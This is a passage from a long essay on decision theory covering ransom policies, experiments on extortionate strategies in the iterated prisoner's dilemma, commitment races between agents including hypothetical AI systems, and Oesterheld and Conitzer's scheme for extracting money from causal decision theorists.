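Kidnappers may also be unaware of a policy, disbelieve it or not care about it. Some assume that a rescue is a cover for a secret payment. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 American kidnappings, and Jenkins thinks most of them were criminal gangs, who don't mind whether the money comes from a government or a family. Other kidnappers want publicity, protection from bombing or concessions from a different government. Many seize whoever is available, and some gangs sell their captives to terrorist groups. A government that refuses to pay can't deter people who choose their victims this way. Nor would a refusal to pay deter ransomware criminals who break into any network they can and learn only afterwards whose files they have.

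A policy can still affect what happens to a hostage after capture. Jenkins describes a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, who found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western ones. New America found that such groups freed 81% of hostages from the European Union, 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons. These groups are also especially hostile to the United States, so the ransom policy may explain only part of the difference. But kidnappers who ignore nationality when they choose a victim may well consider it when they decide what to do with him, and in that case refusing to pay would make kidnappings worse for the hostages without reducing how often they happen.

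Refusing to pay ransoms may not save hostages' lives, even if it does make kidnappings rarer. Suppose that kidnappers take 100 citizens of a country that refuses to pay and kill 47 of them. If paying would have raised the number of kidnappings by 87% and lowered the death rate to 12%, about 22 hostages would have died instead. At these death rates, refusing saves hostages' lives only if paying would nearly quadruple the number of kidnappings. This calculation is rough because it combines estimates from different sets of cases and attributes the whole difference in death rates to policy. It also leaves out the people terrorists kill with weapons they buy with ransom money.

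The conflicting studies could both be partly right. If a ransom encourages a group to kidnap more foreigners of every nationality, payments will increase kidnapping over time, but comparing countries won't show that the ones that pay are worse off. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility, though their data don't test it. The benefits of one country's refusal would then go largely to other countries' citizens, much as the town's refusers protect the few remaining payers.

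South America in the early 1970s offers some support for the view that concessions encourage kidnapping. Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Argentina's government refused concessions, so guerrillas turned to companies, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The refusal may just have moved the threats to people who would pay. Uruguay refused too, but kidnappings continued, many of them for publicity. By the middle of the decade, kidnapping had declined in all three countries despite their different policies. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, which makes the effect of the ransom policies hard to isolate.

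### Extortion without threats

In a laboratory, an experimenter can fix one player's policy and watch how people respond to it. Several experiments use strategies from *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012). The same two players play a prisoner's dilemma many times. In each round, a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A player's surplus is her average payoff minus the 1 she would get if both always defected. A player using an extortionate strategy fixes her surplus at a chosen multiple of her opponent's, whatever he does. She cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for him while she keeps most of the gain, and she makes no explicit threat.

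She needs to remember only the previous round. To get three times his surplus, she can cooperate with probability 11/13 if both cooperated, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only he did, and 0 if both defected. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. Both get 3 in those seven rounds, and in the other four she gets 5 and he gets nothing. She therefore averages 3.73 and he averages 1.91, so her surplus is 2.73 and his is 0.91. If he always defects, they soon reach constant mutual defection and both average 1, so he does better by always cooperating.

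The method works because Press and Dyson can write any weighted sum of the two average scores in terms of a determinant, which is a number computed from a square table. One column of the table depends only on her strategy. She chooses her probabilities to make that column proportional to the one containing the weighted sum of the payoffs. This makes the determinant zero and forces

s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1),

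where s_X is her average score and s_Y is his. He can't escape by remembering more rounds than she does or by changing his strategy quickly.

An opponent who adjusts his play only to raise his own score will tend to yield. If he realizes that the other player could change her strategy too, he may defect, lowering his own score, in the hope that she will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Defecting won't get him better terms if she has fixed her strategy and will not revise it.

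### How people treat extortionate players

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students didn't know they were facing a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, in the same proportions as Press and Dyson's. Two programs were extortionate, with surpluses of 3 and 1.5 times the student's. The other two were generous. They always cooperated after mutual cooperation, sometimes cooperated after a defection, and were designed never to earn more than the student. A student could maximize expected earnings against any of the four by always cooperating.

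The table compares what each program earned in the experiment with what it would have averaged per round in a long game against a player that always cooperates.

| Program | Against a constant cooperator | Against the students |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mildly generous | 30.0 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 30.0 cents | 23.7 cents |

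The extortionate programs came last against real students, although each earned more on average than the students it played. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and in 68% with generous ones. If every program had faced the same cooperative partner, the extortionate ones would have come first. Extortion also earns more than strong generosity against someone who always defects, 10 cents to about 7. A researcher who tested the programs only against partners whose behavior is fixed in this way would therefore miss why generosity earned more against students.

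The students who faced the strongly extortionate program earned about 13 cents a round, when constant cooperation would have earned them about 19. Their resistance cost them 6 cents a round and the program 18. They may not have had time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, but Hilbe and colleagues note that the generous programs were equally complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating. More than half of the students said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

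Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested these explanations with 256 students in groups of 32. They used Hilbe and colleagues' two strong programs, set the game at either 60 or 500 rounds, and told some students that they were playing a computer. Among students who weren't told, the generous program again scored higher at both lengths. Among students who were told, the two programs scored about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortionate program averaged 2.94 a round on Press and Dyson's scale, compared with 2.26 for the generous one. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred.

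The ranking therefore depended on what people believed about their partner as well as on how long they had to learn. Students who knew they were playing a computer may have seen no point in trying to change its behaviour, or they may have minded unfairness less from a machine. If people resist extortion only in the hope of changing their partner's behaviour, they should yield to a person who has visibly committed herself to an extortionate policy, but if they resist because she is unfair, they may not. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy as they treated the computer.

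Some people adopt extortionate strategies themselves. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paired students for 49 rounds and in some games offered €10 to a player who beat her partner by at least 10%. Behaviour resembling extortion appeared only in the games with a bonus. The 19 apparent extortionists did not become more cooperative when their partners defected. Excluding the bonus, they earned less than the nine apparently generous players in the games without one, so extortion was profitable only because of the €10. Becks and Milinski identified both groups by their patterns of play.

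They also asked players whether they would like to play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 for "very much" to 7 for "not at all". Generous players got an average rating of 2.0. Extortionists got 5.1 when only one player in each pair could win the bonus, and 3.5 when either could. Players couldn't act on these ratings, but the ratings suggest that extortionists would have trouble finding partners if people could choose. Most experiments on extortion assign partners, so they measure how people respond to a partner's policy but not whether they would choose that partner.

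Extortion can pay better when the extortionist has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, which included a treatment where partners were replaceable, 13 powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for 16 who didn't. The extortionists' less powerful partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In other games, the attempts caused cooperation to break down.

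It would therefore be a mistake to apply a single rate of resistance from these experiments to every extortionist. In a review of experiments on repeated games, Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) conclude that theoretical models are good at predicting the situations in which people cooperate. In games with no known final round, however, the models have difficulty predicting which strategies people use, and a response rule needs to specify those strategies.

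### How well strangers predict cooperation

Gauthier's cooperators and the driver in the desert both need to recognise who will cooperate. In a 1993 experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, groups of three talked for 30 minutes before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with each other. The players knew about the game in advance and could make non-binding promises. They predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) value the design because it gave players a reason to deceive each other, which much of the research on first impressions lacks.

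In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) point out that such promises turn the task into detecting liars. They had 105 American students talk for ten minutes in groups of three strangers without telling them that a game would follow. Each student then decided whether to keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, who would receive double the amount. The students earned $1 for each correct guess about the others' decisions, but they did not guess reliably better than chance. Other students who watched videos of the conversations did little better. Those who hadn't known about the game while watching came close to beating chance, but their predictions were significantly accurate only for people of the opposite sex. Crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face did not predict defection, although an earlier experiment had linked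 them to selfish choices.

Their game had payoffs of $9, $6, $3 and $0, the same proportions as in the earlier table for constrained maximisers. About 66% of the decisions were to cooperate. If we take that as the share of constrained maximisers, Gauthier's condition requires p, the chance that two cooperators recognise each other, to be at least 2.5 times q, the chance that a cheat exploits a cooperator. Suppose each player identifies both kinds of people correctly with probability a, independently of the other player. Then p is a² and q is a(1 − a), so p/q is a/(1 − a), and a must be above about 72%. If only half the population were constrained maximisers, a would have to be above 75%. Guessing at random makes p and q equal, which does not meet the condition in either population.

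A person can predict most choices correctly without being able to tell cooperators from defectors. Someone who guessed that every student would cooperate would be right 66% of the time but would misjudge every defector. *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* reports the opposite bias. Raters who judged 94 players from brief descriptions, photographs or videos expected cooperation 58.7% of the time, while the actual rate was 74.5%. People this suspicious would turn away many cooperators, so researchers who want to test Gauthier's condition need to measure accuracy separately for cooperators and defectors.

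The accuracy needed also varies from case to case. Paying the driver is the better policy even if he predicts only slightly better than chance. One-boxing has the higher average payoff in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But refusing the town's extortionist is the better policy only if she is at least about 91% accurate, and showing that people can beat chance doesn't establish that they can predict that well. However, she has known her neighbours for years and can remember who paid last time, so experiments with ten-minute conversations don't set an upper limit on her accuracy.

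Observers could also beat chance by using facts that don't change with a person's policy, like the addresses in the extortion example. In an earlier analysis of the same conversations, Manson and colleagues found that students from wealthier neighbourhoods were more likely to cooperate, and that students cooperated more with attractive partners. Observers could use these facts to guess better, so beating chance doesn't show that a prediction would change if a person's policy did. To measure how a policy affects the problems people meet, an experimenter would have to change some players' policies and see whether other people's predictions changed.

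## Commitments made in anticipation of another's theory

In most of the cases so far, one party has had a settled policy and another has responded to it. But both may want to be the one with the settled policy. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10 points, and a driver who swerves loses 20. If neither swerves, they crash and lose 100 each. A driver should therefore swerve if he expects the other to go straight, and go straight if he expects the other to swerve.

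Now suppose one driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the other is watching. She can only go straight, so he will lose 20 by swerving or 100 by not swerving, and he swerves. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to moves like this, in which someone gains by visibly giving up options because doing so changes what others find it best to do. Throwing out the wheel is a commitment, since she binds herself to a later choice so that he will take it into account. It helps her only if he notices, and if he doesn't, she has lost her means of avoiding a crash.

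In a game of Chicken, a driver's decision theory can tempt others to throw out their steering wheels. A CDT follower swerves once he sees that the other driver can't, so anyone who knows he follows CDT can beat him by committing first. An extortionist can similarly profit from knowing that a CDT follower will pay.

### Foreseeing a demand for nine dollars

An ability to predict other people can have the same effect. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, in which two players each write down a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is a man who knows little about his opponent except that it predicts people very well. The opponent is a program that follows UDT and can simulate him completely. He reasons that it will predict whatever he writes and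 adjust, so he writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, because that will earn it $1 and any other number will earn it nothing.

The program would probably have done better if it had been unable to predict him. If he had thought it was guessing, writing 9 would have been reckless, and both players might well have settled on 5. In that case, its skill at prediction cost it $4. A response rule may therefore have to include what an agent can predict as well as which theory it follows, because here a good predictor that gives way faces a demand for $9, while a poor one faces a demand for $5.

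Choosing a whole policy in advance, as UDT's followers do, doesn't necessarily prevent this loss. A policy of writing 5 whatever the man writes would have protected the program if he had known about it, but he can't simulate the program, and he chose his number using only a general idea of how good predictors behave. If the program treats his 9 as independent of its policy, no policy earns it more than $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor loses, and suggest that the man's ignorance gives him something like the advantage of moving first.

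UDT followers can also win. The reference article *Ultimatum Game* describes a CDT follower who must offer a UDT follower part of $10 and can predict her reply to every offer. He predicts that she would reject anything below $9, so he offers $9 and keeps $1. In both games, the player who adapts to the other gets $1. When two UDT followers meet, neither has an obvious claim to be the one who doesn't adapt.

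### Committing before looking

Daniel Kokotajlo described the contest that can result in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It arises between agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a strong enough reason to protect their reputations.

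In Chicken, a driver who looks at the other car and sees that it has no steering wheel will swerve. If she throws out her own wheel before looking, the other driver may look, see that it is gone and swerve instead. She therefore has a reason to commit before she learns whether he has committed. He has the same reason, so both may throw out their wheels without looking.

This can happen even if both of them calculate correctly. Suppose she thinks there is a chance d that he will see her commitment in time and swerve. Committing is then worth

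10d − 100(1 − d)

on average. This is better than the −20 she gets by swerving if d is above 8/11, or about 73%. If each driver puts the chance at 80%, each expects an average loss of 12 points from committing, which is better than a certain loss of 20. Both commit, and both lose 100.

Kokotajlo adds that an agent counts as "first" in such a race if it has made up its mind by the time it learns about the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. An agent can also learn about a commitment by working out what the other is likely to do, so even thinking about the game can weaken its position. This gives it a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

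Early commitments may clash even when both parties mean well. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could get. Suppose they are dividing $10 and one has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives $6.67 to the one that could use the whole sum and $3.33 to the other. If each system has adopted the rule that favours it, they claim $11.67 between them, and each is committed to punishing the other.

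Some object that such fights are rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that a program, unlike a person, could change its own code to make itself carry out a threat. He once resolved to act as an updateless agent from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. He doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome, and he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

### Is there a solution?

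Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when somebody appears committed. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he will agree slightly less than five times in six. On average they then get less than the $5 they could have asked for, and committing earlier won't help them. He expects the correct version of this reasoning to cover other cases too.

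Kokotajlo agreed that agents who reason like this would probably cope well. But they consider how a demand came about, so they aren't the agents he had defined, and he wasn't confident that future AI systems would reason this way.

Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and he thought everybody else had got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Wei Dai didn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought the best anyone can do might be to race as cleverly as possible, or to combine racing with cooperation. Yudkowsky then accepted that there is a structural problem he can't resolve. He had meant to describe properties a solution must have, without claiming to have derived one.

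Martín Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that UDT doesn't remove the danger, even though its followers already act as they would have wanted to commit to acting. A UDT follower playing Chicken decides from her prior whether her choice should depend on what she learns about the other driver. If it does, she can swerve when he has committed, but this gives him a reason to commit. If it doesn't, she removes that reason but may crash. In the example above, she should commit if she starts out 80% confident that he will yield, and swerve if she starts out 60% confident. Two UDT followers who both start at 80% will crash, although both have applied their theory correctly.

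Yudkowsky objected that a UDT follower never needs to avoid information, since she can respond to it as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed but replied that her earlier self must still decide which information should influence which choices. No rule for making that decision works for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

A commenter suggested that agents should always take account of their own calculations and be updateless only about what they observe. Nobody would then have a reason to stop thinking early. Soto replied that this is fine if everyone else does the same, but some agents may see an advantage in ignoring what they have calculated about the others.

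Soto also doesn't assume that more intelligent agents will solve this problem. Greater intelligence helps a player beat a human at Go, but it doesn't help her beat a copy of herself, because the copy improves too. Similarly, more intelligent negotiators may get better both at reaching agreements and at tricking each other out of a larger share. Their skill at reaching agreements might grow faster, but Soto says he has seen no convincing argument that it will.

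### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

In the $10 game, a player who foresees a 9 can accept it by writing 1, or refuse it by writing 5, which leaves both players with nothing. If others know she always accepts, they will write 9. If she refuses every demand above $5, she and someone who thinks his fair share is $5.01 will get nothing. *Ultimatum Game* describes Yudkowsky's compromise, which is to refuse just often enough that asking for more than $5 doesn't pay. If she accepts a 9 with probability q, the demander earns $9q on average, which is less than $5 when q is below 5/9.

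The table applies the same rule to smaller demands, using whole percentages.

| Demand | Chance that she accepts | Demander's average | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

Someone who honestly believes that $6 is fair loses only two cents by asking for it. The other player loses $1.68, which is most of the loss from their disagreement. Yudkowsky accepted some waste because Stuart Armstrong had proved that any bargaining rule that avoids waste gives people a reason to misrepresent their preferences. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the compromise from a formal decision theory. The compromise also starts from a standard of fairness, and the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example had different standards.

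Whether the compromise works better than accepting everything depends on who makes the demands. Suppose a share s of opponents demand $9 whatever she does, and the rest predict her policy and demand as much as it pays them to. If she accepts everything, they all demand $9 and she gets $1 each time. If she accepts a 9 just under five times in nine, the adaptable opponents ask for $5, so she averages almost

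(5/9)s + 5(1 − s).

This is more than $1 as long as s is below 90%.

| Share demanding $9 regardless | Accepting everything | Accepting a 9 five times in nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.00 | $4.56 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.78 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.56 |

Like refusing blackmail, the compromise is advantageous because it deters demands. This advantage also depends on how other people behave, because a demander may not know whom he is dealing with. In an example from the article, most people have a 70% chance of accepting $3 out of $10, so a person who offers $3 and keeps $7 averages $4.90. A few softer people have a 90% chance of accepting, so he averages $6.30 with them. If more than one person in 14 is soft, offering $3 pays better than offering $5. The others can then restore the deterrent only by refusing more often. If a fifth of people are soft, the rest must accept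 $3 no more than about 67% of the time.

People in experiments on the ultimatum game refuse more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. The article quotes acceptance rates of 96% for an offer of $5 out of $10, 79% for $4, 45% for $3, 27% for $2 and 20% for $1. At those rates, someone offering $4 would earn $4.74 on average, and someone offering $1 would earn only $1.80. People were also far more willing to accept $2 when they knew the rules prevented the other player from offering more, which suggests they were reacting to the choice to make a low offer as well as to the amount. The same behaviour could come from a dislike of being treated badly, so it doesn't show they were reasoning as Yudkowsky recommends.

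The compromise requires a larger sacrifice in Chicken. Suppose the fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth −5 to each driver. To make committing worse than the coin toss, a driver who sees a committed opponent must go straight at least 14% of the time, which lowers her average payoff in those encounters from −20 to about −31. In a discussion with a commenter about going straight in such cases, Soto asked why she would do so after learning that the other driver can't swerve. If she would change her mind at that point, an opponent who can predict this has no reason to avoid committing.

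### Who made the inflexible demander?

The 90% threshold assumes that the share of inflexible demanders doesn't depend on her policy. But an adaptable opponent may be able to make himself inflexible, or build a machine that always demands $9. If she accepts every demand from a machine, he has a reason to build one. *Ultimatum Game* therefore recommends granting a designed robot's demand for $9 at most 55% of the time. The advice is different if nobody designed the obstacle. A farmer shouldn't turn down part of a harvest because a field gives her an "unfair" return on her work, since refusing won't make any field yield more.

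This advice requires her to tell the two cases apart. Suppose she always accepts a 9 from a natural source and accepts one from a machine five times in nine, but a machine has a chance m of passing as natural. Somebody who builds a machine then averages

9[m + (1 − m) × 5/9] = 5 + 4m,

which is more than $5 whenever m is above zero. To deter him, she must accept less often from the machines she recognizes. If m is 10%, she can accept at most about 51% of the time. If m is above 5/9, she can't deter him even by refusing every machine she recognizes.

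She gains little by making an exception for natural demanders if they are uncommon. If they make up 10% of her opponents, the exception is worth about four cents a game on average. But if the exception leads an adaptable opponent to build a machine, she loses more than $4 each time she plays him. She should make the exception only if natural demanders are common or hard to imitate, and fields of grain are both common and hard to imitate.

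King, a writer on LessWrong, used a stone of this kind to argue that no decision theory is best in every problem. In his version of the $10 game, the opponent follows logical decision theory, a collective name for FDT, UDT and similar theories. Two followers of that theory average at most $5 each when they play each other, because the game is symmetrical. A stone that happens to have "$9" written on it gets $9 against the same opponent, because she can't influence the stone and so writes $1.

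King's argument applies to any other agent as well. If an agent gives way to a natural $9 stone, the stone does better against that agent than a copy of the agent would. If the agent doesn't give way, it does worse against the stone than an agent that does. Either way, there is a problem in which something else does better than the agent.

One critic replied that the game isn't fair, because the opponent gives way to a natural stone but would resist a player who deliberately imitated one. The stone and the imitator both write 9, so the payoff depends on how the 9 came about. King answered that someone who follows a decision theory may well face others who follow it. If playing against them is an unfair problem, then the theory makes its own followers unfair opponents. This is a serious difficulty for ranking theories only on fair problems, because the ranking would leave out many of the encounters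 in which FDT and UDT differ most from CDT.

One way to restore fairness is to treat whoever made the machine as the player. His policy is to build a machine that demands $9 or not to build one, and his payoff depends on which he does. A natural stone has no maker, so nobody's policy produced its $9 demand. Another commenter argued that a builder who chose a $9 stone for his AI system because of the stone's record would average slightly less than $5. Someone choosing a decision theory can't choose to have been a natural stone. King's argument still shows that no theory wins every problem, but in a ranking of theories that people could adopt, natural stones should count as opponents, not competitors.

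### Committing without looking at the other side

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that nobody needs to rush to commit. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) A commitment can't influence someone who hasn't read it, so each side can think carefully and settle its own demand before examining the other. Since neither knows what the other will ask for, an extreme demand is risky, and the post predicts that both will ask for about half.

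The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose each side has committed to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each loss triggers a further penalty on the other side, until both have 47%. The second penalty is meant to deter large demands made in the hope that the other side has asked for little. Without it, someone could demand 70%, get it if the other had asked for only 30%, and still keep 49% if the other had asked for 51%.

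Both sides lose much more when their demands overlap more. If both demand d% under the same rule, each gets 200 − 3d percent of the pie, so two demands for 60% leave each side with 20%, and two demands for two thirds leave nothing. According to the post, superintelligent agents will address this problem by guessing each other's demands well. Those guesses could be wrong if the agents have different ideas of fairness, as Kokotajlo's two AI systems do.

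The post's author added doubts within days. The plan requires each side to work out a sensible demand without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be influenced by it. On 13 April, the author still gave the plan a 75% chance of working, but by 16 April had noticed a more serious flaw. A careful agent might add an exception to its commitment and give way to an opponent who had become inflexible without knowing about the exception. The exception didn't cause that inflexibility, so giving way seems to do the agent no harm. But then people who commit hastily and in ignorance can win, and the race may start again.

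A commenter on the same post gave a reason not to make the exception. Refusing to deal with an inflexible machine is meant to influence the decision to build it. If people learn that they can profit by building such machines and hiding their origin, everyone else will start to suspect all machines and stones, and the disguise will stop working. The author thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but was less certain that they would. The refusal has to influence people who commit without simulating the agent, and the author could only suggest that these people might reason enough like the agent to anticipate the refusal.

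### Delay and renegotiation

A protocol called Boomerang would instead let the drivers withdraw their commitments. They register their commitments with a trusted body, which records the times. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, say a minute. Before the delay ends, each driver submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw his commitment, and nobody can reveal a decision early. A driver may make his decision depend on another driver's only if the other driver's commitment becomes final first.

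Suppose one driver registers a commitment to go straight, and a second driver does the same a moment later without seeing hers. The second driver can then submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if the first does not withdraw hers. She keeps hers, so he swerves. She gains 10 points and he loses 20, but they avoid losing 100 each. Another rule lets them bargain during the delay. He might propose that they both stop, with him declaring her the winner and giving her one point. She would then get 11 and he would lose only 1.

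The protocol prevents an accidental crash only if the second driver is willing to withdraw. He may stand firm because he hopes the first will lose her nerve or because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness. Drivers could also make commitments outside the system, or announce a decision and pay an agent to seal and submit it for them. The proposal therefore depends on getting nearly everyone to use the same body and to penalize those who don't.

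Even if every driver participates, the one who registers first gets the better outcome, so the protocol still rewards speed. It also orders commitments by clock time, whereas Kokotajlo's races depend on what each side has learned when it decides. If a program has already decided to stand firm against anyone who would withdraw, an opponent who can predict this gains nothing by registering first.

Another approach keeps people's demands the same but changes what happens when they clash. Each person adds a clause to her demand in which she offers to replace a clash with an outcome better for both, provided the other person has added the same clause. This form of renegotiation resembles the safe Pareto improvements that Oesterheld and Conitzer study. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

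The main difficulty is that the clause may encourage people to demand more. Suppose players of the $10 game each demand either $4 or $6. A demand for $4 always succeeds, and a demand for $6 fails only against another $6. If people switch to whichever demand is doing better, a third of them end up demanding $6. One game in nine then ends in a clash, and both groups average $4 per game.

Adding a clause that gives both players $2 after a clash raises the average to $4.22 if nobody changes their demands. But the clause also makes demanding $6 less risky, so more people will do it. The population settles again when half of them demand $6. A quarter of games then end in a clash, and everyone is back to averaging $4. To keep the gain, people would have to know what each opponent would have demanded without the clause, and offer it only to those who would have made the same demand.

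## Choosing a form of ranking once others adapt

People who demand more once they know that an opponent will renegotiate are adapting to her policy, just as the extortionist adapts to her neighbours' policies. To rank policies or theories when others adapt, a researcher has to hold something fixed. She could fix how responders behave, only what opponents want (letting them work out their best reply), or only the list of policies that everybody chooses from. These approaches can rank the same policies differently.

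### A fixed distribution over response rules

Even if the frequency of threats depends on people's policies, the mix of extortionists may not. Let ν(R) be the share of responders who follow response rule R, and let V*_R(T) be theory T's score on the problems it brings on itself under that rule. The theory's overall score is

W(T) = Σ ν(R) · V*_R(T),

where the sum runs over response rules. The shares are the same for every theory, although the problems its followers meet are not. Each theory gets a single number, so the ranking is complete apart from ties.

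Suppose 100 extortionists work in the region, and each year one of them, picked by chance, considers each neighbour. Ninety-five are selective and threaten known payers 90% of the time and known refusers 2% of the time, as in the original example. The other five threaten everybody 90% of the time. Payers lose $90 a year on average. Refusers lose

0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $900 = $64.

Refusing ranks first, which was impossible when the frequency of threats was fixed. It stays first as long as more than about 92% of the extortionists are selective.

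If responders care only about policies, nobody can score higher on W than a UDT follower whose prior matches ν, because she picks the policy with the highest expected score under her prior, which is what W measures. Such a ranking therefore mostly tests whether her beliefs about responders are accurate. If she wrongly believes that every extortionist is selective, she may do worse than someone who always pays.

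The method fails when responders change their behaviour according to which theories are common. Suppose refusing catches on. Selective extortionists live off payers, so half of them give up and nobody replaces them. The five indiscriminate ones act out of malice and carry on. People whom a former extortionist would have considered now have a safe year. A refuser then loses

0.475 × $20 + 0.05 × $900 = $54.50

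a year on average, and a payer loses 0.525 × $90 = $47.25. Everyone is safer than before, but paying now ranks first. The order flips when fewer than about 58 of the 95 selective extortionists remain. If people respond by going back to paying, the selective extortionists have a reason to return.

The researcher could describe the extortionists more fully by letting each rule depend on how many people pay. The shares in ν would then stay fixed, but each theory's score would depend on the population. She would have to choose a population to get a single ranking, and people who acted on the ranking would change that population. Her advice could still be sound for one person in a large region, or where responders adapt slowly.

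### An offer tailored to CDT

An extortionist with a fixed rule may miss better ways to profit from her target. Someone who knows how the target decides can design a decision problem around that. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who does this to followers of CDT. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

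If he buys a box, there is a 75% chance that she foresaw it and left that box empty. On average, its contents are worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so he loses 25 cents. Followers of EDT and FDT therefore buy nothing.

A CDT follower treats the contents as settled and uses the probabilities he had before deciding. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. He expects to gain at least

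0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

from buying that box, so he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The seller can profit even if she predicts which of the two boxes the buyer will choose only slightly better than chance, as long as she adjusts the prize. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit with any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, for example, she could set the prize at $2.10, and the buyer would expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

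Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale of the boxes for 20 cents. A CDT follower who can't commit in advance to refusing the boxes foresees that he will buy one and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept his money by turning down both offers.

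In Newcomb's problem, a CDT follower only misses out on most of a gift. Here he loses money on average, which gives the seller a reason to come back. If she made the original offer once a week to each CDT follower in town, each would lose an average of $13 a year. She would have no reason to approach people who wouldn't buy.

### How defenders of CDT can reply

A defender of CDT can deny that anyone could predict a CDT follower well enough. This is hard to maintain when the follower is a program whose source code the seller has read. People are also somewhat predictable, even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

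The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the coin, the buyer makes 50 cents on average. But CDT doesn't require him to toss one, because he never expects tossing it to earn him more than buying the box that looks better to him. The seller could also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing it would then cause the buyer to lose money, so under CDT he shouldn't do it.

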